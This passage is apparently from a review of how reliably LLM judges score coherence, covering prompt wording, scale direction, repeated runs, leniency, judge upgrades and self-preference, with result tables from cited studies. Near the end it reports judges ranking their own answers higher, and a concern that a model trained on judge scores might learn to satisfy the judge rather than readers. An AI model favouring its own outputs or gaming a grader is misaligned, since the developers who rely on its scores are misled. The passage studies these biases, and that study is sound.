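De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested contradictions between separate parts of a short story. They used 25 pairs of stories, most of them from research on human reading. The two versions of each story are identical except for one passage. In the incoherent version of the title story, Mary is a vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger. Six open models rated the coherence of every story from 1 to 7:

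| Model | Coherent version | Contradictory version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, with reasoning | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 |

Four of the six models lowered their rating by less than a point. De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not solve the problem, and the distilled Llama model's results support that conclusion. The Qwen results are more encouraging, since the 8B model with reasoning separated the versions better than a model nine times its size without reasoning.

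The models' internal workings were more sensitive to the contradiction than their ratings were. All six models assigned the conflicting sentence a lower probability in the contradictory version. A simple classifier using a model's internal activations at that sentence identified the incoherent version at least 80% of the time. When it used activations from the end of the story, its accuracy fell to between 60% and 82%. One explanation is that a model retains less information about the contradiction as it processes more text. Another is that the classifier was detecting surprise rather than incoherence.

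Results from older models may not apply to current ones. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of objects in a fictional landscape. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, did so in 99%. Contradictions are probably harder to find in ordinary prose than in a list of positions.

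Distance between conflicting passages may not be the main difficulty. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that models were worst at spotting contradictions within a single document, with accuracies from 0.6% to 45.6%. When two separate documents disagreed, most models did as well or slightly better when the documents were far apart than when they were close together. That test also used older models, and its results for conflicts between documents may not hold for conflicts between paragraphs.

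Edits often cause contradictions by changing a fact but not a sentence that depends on it. If an editor corrects a system's accuracy from 95% to 60%, a later sentence that calls the system "highly accurate" has to change too. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether LLM editors make such follow-up changes in scientific manuscripts. The best editor missed about 30% of the harder cases, in which the dependent claim was implicit or freely worded. A judge that checks only the corrected figure would miss these errors too.

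Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested nine types of damage, but not the deletion of an antecedent (the words that an expression such as "the latter" refers to). The results for contradictions are probably a better guide to it than those for shuffled sentences. Like a contradiction, the broken reference in the committee edit leaves every remaining sentence grammatical and in its original order, so a judge can detect it only by working out what the sentences mean together.

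### One altered sentence in a longer document

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio et al., 2026) measured how much a single altered sentence changes a score. Seven judges compared Wikipedia extracts with copies that had one sentence changed, and rated how similar the two were in meaning from 0 to 100. The change inserted "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name. The altered sentence had between zero and nine sentences on each side, so the longest extracts had 19. The task resembles grading an edit with both versions in view, although it measures similarity rather than coherence.

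The position of the alteration made little difference to most judges' scores. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised alterations in the first half of a text more than those in the second, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. For the other five judges, the gap was at most about one point. The gap also depended on the prompt. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score bands, Gemma 4's gap for an inserted "not" shrank from 6.0 points to 0.9.

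Length had a larger effect. All seven judges gave higher scores to longer extracts, in which the altered sentence was a smaller share of the text. For extracts of 15 to 19 sentences with an inserted "not", GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. A high score for similarity is reasonable when 18 of 19 sentences are the same, but it might not be for coherence, because one sentence that contradicts the rest can mislead a reader even in a long document.

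A coherence judge that scores a document on overall impression may give too little weight to local damage in the same way. A drop of 5 points out of 100 corresponds to 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 5, which probably wouldn't show up in a whole-number score. The rubric in the illustrative prompt is meant to avoid this by basing the score on the document's worst problem rather than the average quality of its sentences.

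The surrounding text affected the judges' scores. When Aksoy and colleagues replaced the neighbouring sentences with text on an unrelated topic, similarity scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and alteration. They suggest that an alteration lowers the score more in its original setting because it can contradict the sentences around it. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for coherence scoring, which depends on relations between sentences.

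They also tested invariance by having Gemma 4 compare documents with exact copies of themselves. Under the prompts that asked for a score, identical documents scored 100 in more than 99% of comparisons. Another prompt had the model break each document into short factual statements, which a program then compared. Identical documents averaged only 58 under this method, because the model extracted different statements each time. An altered copy outscored an exact copy of the same length in about 40% of comparisons, so the method was nearly useless for detecting the alterations.

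### When other faults lower the coherence score

A judge that lowers its score for damaged coherence may also lower it for faults that have nothing to do with coherence. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this with 18 types of damage, each aimed at one quality of a text. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each type should affect. This is how far GPT-3.5's coherence score fell, in points:

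| Damage | Intended target | Fall in coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable linking words | Coherence | 0.05 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 |
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 1.16 |
| Words in the wrong order | Grammar | 1.74 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Accuracy | 2.91 |

The "coherence" score fell nearly eight times as far for spelling mistakes as for sentences in the wrong order. So if an editor corrected the spelling but broke a reference, a judge like this one might raise the score. GPT-4 was more sensitive to the damage it should have caught, but worse at ignoring damage to other qualities. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently.

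The study also shows that researchers had tested judges for both sensitivity and invariance before 2026, although Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to measure sensitivity. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which came out a few months before their paper, also combines edits that should change a verdict with paraphrases and formatting changes that should not.

Judges have improved since 2024 in at least one respect. Sentence order barely affected GPT-3.5's scores, but shuffling sentences had a large effect on the scores of both judges tested by Liu, Zhu and colleagues. Their test did not include spelling mistakes or conflicts with a source, so it doesn't show whether those faults affect newer judges' coherence scores.

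More recent evidence suggests that judges do not always follow the criterion they receive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubric while keeping the same 1,000 medical conversations and answers. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases when the answers came from Gemma and 32.2% when they came from Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, and mistakes in them may account for some of the failures. The rest suggest that the judge was partly grading the answer's general quality, regardless of the rubric.

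The same problem can appear when a judge scores several criteria at once. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges tend to give similar scores on every criterion even when a text is clearly weaker on some of them. This is called a halo effect, and people show it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly a rater's scores on different criteria correlated after accounting for real differences between essays. People and 12 LLM judges scored two sets of essays with the same form. The median correlation for the judges was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second. The two human raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. By this measure, most of the judges separated the criteria better than the people did.

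Grading each criterion in a separate prompt should reduce the halo effect, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used separate judgments in its main runs. But separate prompts may not be enough, because when Hu and colleagues asked for one criterion at a time, GPT-3.5 still lowered the coherence score by more than a point for bad spelling.

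## How prompt wording, rating scale and repeated runs change the score

A coherence score can also change when the document stays exactly the same. A judge may return a different number when it runs the same prompt again, or when a developer rewords the prompt or rearranges its rubric. Researchers test these three effects separately:

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What researchers measure |
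|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | Text, model and prompt | Nothing | How often the results differ |
| Rewording | Text, model, scale and question | The words of the instruction | How much more often the results differ than in repeated runs |
| New layout | Text, model and the description of each quality level | The order, labels or numbering of the levels | How often the score changes once both versions are on the same scale |

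Repeated runs of the same prompt give the baseline for testing changes to the wording or rating scale. If 10% of a judge's scores change between identical runs and 15% change after a rewording, the new wording adds only about 5 percentage points.

### The same prompt run again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The pairs covered ten kinds of task, including writing, coding and maths. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes this a hard test.

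The flip rate is the share of runs that do not give the most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Most pairs got the same verdict in nearly every run, while eight of the 29 had a flip rate above 20% with each judge. The highest was 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If 14% of runs give the minority verdict, that chance is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%.

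At a temperature of 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider's computers process each request. The order of the answers, which the main experiment randomised between runs, may also have caused some of them. If the order also varied at temperature 0, a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict even if its output weren't random.

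Direct scoring avoids this problem because the judge sees one answer at a time. Each judge also scored every answer 50 times from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. Averaging four runs would halve that margin. Random variation accounted for 45% of the variance in the scores, but this share is high partly because the answers had such similar average scores, 9.3 and 9.4. It would probably be lower for edits that ranged from poor to excellent.

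The best evidence on repeated coherence scores comes from Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*. They had 25 judges score SummEval summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, mostly at a temperature of 0, and ran each prompt twice. Nineteen of the judges gave the same score both times in at least 90% of cases. The least consistent judge, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, did so in 63%. A temperature of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee repeatable scores, and developers have to check the specific judge they use.

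The software used to run the model also affects how repeatable its scores are. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it gave the same coherence score on 99.8% of repeats. Agreement fell to 68.4% when they ran it through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent the summaries in batches of 50 and offered no control over temperature. A coding assistant asked to grade a folder of edits may therefore give much less stable scores than the same model called directly.

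### The same request in different words

Yagubyan also tested two prompts on ten questions, with 20 runs per prompt for each judge. One prompt told the model it was "an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in five of 20 cases, two with GPT-4o mini and three with GPT-4.1 mini.

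This is weak evidence about the effect of wording. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts runs from about 11% to 47%. The second prompt changed the procedure as well as the phrasing. And if two answers are nearly tied, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt could produce different majorities by chance.

*JudgeSense* addresses the last problem by comparing rewording with repetition. Bellibatlu and colleagues assembled 880 items covering four tasks from datasets with human labels. They gave the judge each item with two of five instructions written for its task. One coherence instruction began "Rate the coherence of this text" and another asked "How coherent is the following text?" All five coherence instructions asked for a number from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent).

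Their consistency measure is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings. From this they subtract the share that get the same verdict when the judge runs one wording twice. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, 79.2% of coherence scores matched across wordings and 99.8% matched across repeats, so rewording cost 20.6 percentage points of agreement. These were the average losses:

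| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two chatbot replies | A or B | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Related models may share the same weakness, so Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by developer before testing these averages. With this grouping, only the losses for coherence and accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest difference they considered meaningful.

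Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the number of possible answers, because a judge has more chances to change its answer with five options than with two. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who accepts edits scoring 4 or more. It means that rewording the prompt changed about seven more pass-or-fail decisions per 100 summaries than running the same prompt twice did.

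The judges also differed more on coherence than on any other task. Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 33.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 33.0 for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 6.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 7.2 for Kimi K3. A small loss can also occur when a judge's scores are already unstable. The DeepSeek judge with 63.0% agreement between repeats had 62.8% agreement between wordings, because its scores already varied so much that rewording could hardly make them worse. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left judges out of a task's average if their repeat agreement on it was below 90%.

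Most of the coherence scores that changed moved by one point, so a one-point difference between two documents scored with differently worded prompts is weak evidence that one is more coherent.

The current version of *JudgeSense* fixes two serious faults in the April 2026 version. The old pairwise tasks always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose A looked perfectly consistent. One instruction also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made judges that followed it look inconsistent. However, nobody has independently checked that the reworded instructions in the current version require exactly the same judgement.

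The *JudgeSense* results may not carry over fully to a detailed coherence prompt. Its instructions were one or two sentences long and didn't define coherence or describe what a score of 2, 3 or 4 means. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. A fuller rubric might make the scores steadier because it leaves less to interpretation, but *JudgeSense* did not test one.

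### Whether answer matching explains the differences

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the methods researchers use to mark answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. One common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores what the model writes. Another looks for exact wording, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

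The marking method strongly affected how much scores varied between prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the researchers compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge marked the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

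On mathematics problems, a matching program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the LLM judge's. This supports Hua and colleagues' explanation, because the program still used fixed rules but no longer rejected correct answers for being written differently.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this experiment varied the prompts given to the models being tested, while theirs varied the judge's prompt. Replacing a rigid marking program with an LLM judge may remove one source of error, but it doesn't show how stable the judge is. They also argue that loose answer matching cannot inflate their results, because their judges choose from a few fixed labels.

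Formatting problems do not explain the loss of 18 points on coherence. *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, but no judge gave unreadable answers to more than 0.8% of the coherence prompts, which is far too few to account for the loss. On the relevance task, however, much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent disagreement came from formatting, because 33% of its answers were unreadable in one set of prompts and 12% in the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues left that result out of their average.

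### The same rubric laid out differently

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed how the prompt presented the five quality levels but kept the levels' descriptions the same. The standard version listed the levels from 1 to 5. Other versions listed them from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. In a separate test, they added a reference answer labelled with its score.

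The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 chatbot responses with a specific rubric for each task:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 24% | 29% | 31% | 46% |
| Levels in random order | 23% | 31% | 26% | 28% | 35% |
| Letters E to A | 18% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 31% |
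| Roman numerals i to v | 17% | 20% | 29% | 22% | 33% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 46% | 39% | 38% | 35% | 36% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of layout, because Li and colleagues did not run the standard prompt twice. They used a temperature of 0, but some scores would still have changed between identical runs. The missing baseline also weakens their conclusion that these effects are smaller in larger models. More of Qwen3-8B's scores changed than Qwen3-32B's, but in *JudgeSense* the smaller model's coherence judgments were also less consistent, with 72.8% agreement against 97.6%. Some of the apparent effect of layout on the smaller model may therefore be its ordinary inconsistency.

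Changing the layout of the rating scale can change many scores without making a judge noticeably better or worse. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores by an average of 1.2 points, but the rank correlation with human scores only rose from 0.567 to 0.584. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts, such as descending order, but avoiding random order. Their results give only limited support to that advice, since random order produced GPT-4o's highest correlation on this dataset, 0.595.

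Including a reference answer had a larger effect, but a reference answer adds information as well as changing the layout. Giving the judge an example answer scored 5 produced some of the best agreement with human scores. When the example was labelled 1 to 4, several judges tended to give scores closer to that label. Li and colleagues began the study after noticing something similar in a financial advice system, where adding one example of a 4-point response shifted the scores of unrelated responses.

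The layout of a 1-to-5 coherence rubric can therefore affect the scores. The illustrative prompt lists its levels from 5 to 1, and reversing that order could change some scores even if every description stayed the same. Adding a sample edit that deserves a 3 could change more of them. A developer who makes either change should rescore the earlier edits before comparing them with new ones.

### Scales on which 1 is best

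Some rubrics give the best text the lowest number, as in a ranking or a scale of how serious a fault is. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether this numbering changes the scores. Seven judges scored texts twice with the usual numbering and then with the numbering reversed. To compare the two directions on a five-point scale, they subtracted each reversed score from 6, so a 1 became a 5.

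The table shows the results for six of the judges on SummEval summaries, combining scores for coherence, factual consistency and relevance:

| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score after reversal | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4.2 points |
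| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Reversing the rating scale reduced Gemma 4's agreement with its original scores four times as much as it reduced GPT-5.4's. About four fifths of each judge's scores stayed the same after the reversal, but Gemma 4 was far more consistent than GPT-5.4 when the scale didn't change. Without the repeated run, the two judges would have looked equally resistant to reversal.

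Coherence seems to be one of the more vulnerable criteria. For six of the seven judges, the largest loss on SummEval was for coherence or relevance, and the smallest was for factual consistency. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a judge can check factual consistency against the source but has to form an overall impression to judge coherence. They present this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit well with their result on another benchmark, where safety was among the most affected criteria despite fairly explicit rubrics.

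They also propose scoring each text in both directions and averaging the two results. This improved agreement with individual human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons with a single score. But averaging any two scores may help, so a fairer comparison is with the average of two scores in the same direction. In 20 such tests, mixing the directions never clearly beat both of the same-direction averages, so the benefit may come mostly from averaging.

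A coherence rubric should use 5 for the best text, as most do. If a team already has scores from a scale where 1 is best, subtracting each score from 6 reverses them, but the results might not match what the judge would have given on an ordinary scale.

### Comparing a 1-to-5 score with a 1-to-10 score

A judge will usually look less consistent on a 10-point scale than on a five-point scale, even if its assessments are equally steady. Suppose texts are spread evenly over the range of quality, each score covers an equal part of that range, and a new prompt raises every assessment by 5% of the range. Each boundary between scores is then crossed by 5% of the texts. A five-point scale has four boundaries, so 20% of the texts get a different score. A 10-point scale has nine, so 45% of them do.

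The judge's scores change by the same average amount on both scales, 5% of the full range. On the five-point scale, 20% of texts move by one step out of the four between lowest and highest. On the 10-point scale, 45% move by one step out of nine. Comparisons between scales should therefore use the average change as a share of the full range instead of the percentage of scores that stayed the same.

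Doubling a score to convert it from a five-point to a ten-point scale turns the lowest score, 1, into a 2. The formula 1 + (score − 1) × 9/4 keeps 1 at 1 and turns 5 into 10, so a 4 becomes 7.75. In the other direction, DiffEval's cut-off of 9 out of 10 becomes 4.56 out of 5, which only a 5 would pass if the scores were whole numbers.

Even the correct formula assumes that a judge uses both scales the same way, which it may not. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate how positive or how toxic sentences were on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), then converted all the scores to the 1 to 7 scale. For toxicity, changing only the scale moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the large shifts involved the −3 to 3 scale, probably because its midpoint, 0, looks like "neutral" instead of "moderately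 toxic".

With that scale excluded, switching between the other scales changed the average toxicity score by a mean of only 0.07 points. This suggests that ordinary scales can give similar averages, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test 1-to-5 or 1-to-10 scales, and they did not test coherence. To compare coherence scores from those two scales, a developer would need to score the same set of edits with both.

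### Similar accuracy, different leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff reach a more reassuring overall conclusion than the studies of individual scores. Across all their rating designs, the judges' average scores differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points on the 1-to-7 scale. The conclusions differ partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The typical error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. Judging the tone of one sentence may also be easier than judging the coherence of a whole document.

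In a second experiment, the same ten models were given the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and judged whether other answers to them were correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested each model with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs. The designs' accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, and lowering the reasoning effort made almost no difference.

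The designs differed much more in leniency, which the study defines as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. A judge that makes ten errors, eight of them by accepting incorrect answers, has a leniency of 80%. More detailed prompts made the judges stricter. The last two columns here follow from the published error counts and leniency rates:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong passes in 12,000 | Wrong fails in 12,000 |
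|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with rules and examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt produced 81 fewer wrong passes than the basic prompt but 150 more wrong fails. As with DiffEval's cut-off, the choice between the prompts depends on which error is more harmful.

Judge models with similar accuracy differed even more in leniency. GLM-5.3 was 96.7% accurate with a leniency of 86.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 96.4% accurate with a leniency of 44.2%. Because both made few errors, their pass rates differed by only about 3 percentage points.

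The same difference in leniency would matter much more for coherence, where judges make more mistakes. Suppose two judges each misjudge 30 of 100 edits. With GLM-5.3's leniency, about 26 of those errors would be wrong passes and 4 would be wrong fails, which raises the pass rate by about 22 points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency, about 13 would be wrong passes and 17 wrong fails, which lowers it by about 4 points. The two pass rates would differ by about 26 points even though the judges are equally accurate.

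The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because the correct labels came partly from the judges themselves. Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted an answer as correct when at least 90% of the designs agreed on it, and decided the other 47 cases by hand. Average accuracy on those harder cases was only 64.4%.

One study recommends minimal prompts where possible, since extra detail did not improve accuracy. That advice may not suit coherence, because published definitions of coherence disagree about matters such as unclear references, whereas most people and models have a similar idea of what a positive sentence is. Even in that study, detailed prompts made toxicity ratings agree better with human ones.

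### How a change in leniency can reverse a pass rate

A stricter prompt can reverse a comparison between two editors without changing the order of any of their edits. Suppose each editor revises five documents, the pass mark is 4, and the scores are weighted averages like G-Eval's. The stricter prompt lowers every score by half a point:

| | Scores, lenient prompt | Passes | Scores, strict prompt | Passes |
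|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor X | 4.4, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1, 4.0 | 5 of 5 | 3.9, 3.8, 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 | 0 of 5 |
| Editor Y | 4.8, 4.7, 4.6, 3.4, 3.0 | 3 of 5 | 4.3, 4.2, 4.1, 2.9, 2.5 | 3 of 5 |

With the lenient prompt, eight of the ten edits pass and editor X looks better, but with the strict prompt only three pass and editor Y looks better. The ten edits are in the same order both times, so the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Editor X's average is also slightly higher with both prompts, at 4.2 to 4.1 with the lenient one and 3.7 to 3.6 with the strict one.

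The reversal happens because X's scores are all just above the pass mark, while Y's are well above or well below it. Coherence scores often bunch together, as the direct scores in ParaReval did, so a small shift could move many edits across the pass mark. A pass mark that worked with one prompt may therefore be too strict or too lenient with another.

Changing a prompt rarely shifts every score by the same amount, so it can also change the rankings. When Kim and colleagues reversed the scale on SummEval, Kendall's tau between the original and reversed-scale rankings of summarisation systems ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.96 for Gemma 4. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.82 means about one in 11 pairs of systems changed order.

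Human verdicts on the same edits are needed to show which of the two prompts gives a pass rate closer to the truth, and most researchers do not report such a check. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), an analysis of papers on text generation, found that fewer than 8% of studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement (cited in Vaugrante and Hagendorff). Some of the others may have relied on earlier validation of the same judge, but that validation may no longer apply if they changed the prompt or the scale.

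## How the choice of judge model changes the score, and what judges favour

Replacing the judge model can change a document's coherence score even if the document, the prompt and the scale stay the same. Part of the change may be a gain in accuracy, because some judges make fewer mistakes. The rest comes from differences in leniency and from preferences unrelated to coherence, such as for longer text or for the judge's own style.

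### Replacing the judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the texts fixed and upgraded the judge in two ways. They moved to larger models in the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and to newer releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They also tested two judges from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro. The table shows how often the judges gave the correct verdict on four labelled datasets:

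| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs chosen to mislead judges) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (user preferences) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Larger judges were not always better. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a statistically significant gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On the three pairwise datasets, no MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points.

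Irrelevant changes affected stronger judges' verdicts less. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest MiniMax release had the highest rate of the MiniMax models, 14.7%, so a newer version isn't necessarily more consistent.

Two judges with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts. If each gets 85 of 100 comparisons right, they may disagree on anywhere from 0 to 30. A developer who replaces one with the other could see many verdicts change while the accuracy stays the same.

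How much an upgrade helps also depends on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 agreed with human preferences about equally well on MT-Bench (kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). On JudgeBench, which uses objective correctness, their kappas rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Neither benchmark measures coherence, so the rankings can't show which model would judge it best.

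The audit also found that judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, but their kappas were much lower, at 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't fully explain this gap, although Norman and colleagues give it as the reason. If chance agreement is one third, as they estimate, 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, so the judges probably handled ties badly.

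### When the judge changes without notice

A company can update a hosted model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues warn that such updates are sometimes unannounced, and they describe their results as a snapshot of March and April 2026. They did not measure how much any judge changed over time.

Suppose an editing tool's average coherence score rises from 4.1 in March to 4.3 in June. If an update in between made the judge score the same documents 0.2 points higher, the tool has not improved. The scores alone can't show whether the tool improved or the judge's scoring changed. Comparing two tools on the same day is safer, since the same version of the judge scores both.

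Averaging several judges' scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges' scores to predict simulated human ratings. To imitate effects such as model drift, they then made the scores harsher, more generous or less extreme without changing the order of the texts. After these changes, a plain average of the scores explained up to 40% less of the variation in the ratings. A trained formula for combining the scores was less affected.

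### Why repeated votes add little

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if its errors vary from one call to the next. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if every call repeats the same mistake. On LLMBar it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

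Their formula shows what this means for a judge that is right 80% of the time:

| Votes | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if errors correlate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

The formula predicted the accuracy of real repeated votes to within two percentage points, while assuming the votes were independent typically gave an error of eight or nine points. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voters would, so changing the model doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

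For the committee edit, a judge that overlooks "the latter" on one call will probably overlook it on the next four.

### G-Eval and the GPT-3.5 summaries

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by related models. Liu and colleagues looked for it in 2023 using news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. They grouped pairs of summaries by whether annotators had preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated the two equal, then scored all the summaries using G-Eval with GPT-4.

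GPT-3.5's summaries scored higher on average in all three groups, even where people had preferred the human-written ones. The differences were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to compare, as the very low agreement among annotators suggests. If their preferences were close to random, the three groups would contain much the same mix of summaries, and a slight overall advantage for GPT-3.5 would appear in all of them. The second is that a model may apply the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it grades.

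GPT-4 was grading summaries from a related model rather than its own, and the experiment included none from another company's model. It therefore can't show whether the result reflects a preference for OpenAI's models, a preference for machine-written text in general, or a real difference in quality.

Liu and colleagues were also concerned that a model trained with high G-Eval scores as its reward might learn to meet the judge's criteria for a good summary instead of a reader's.

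### Separating quality from favouritism

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right, because its answers may be the best. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality. The result therefore depends on how accurately the gold judgments reflect that quality.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. To measure a model's bias towards its own answer, the researchers subtracted the rank it gave that answer from the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked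 it second, the bias was 2.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Places it moved its own answers up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

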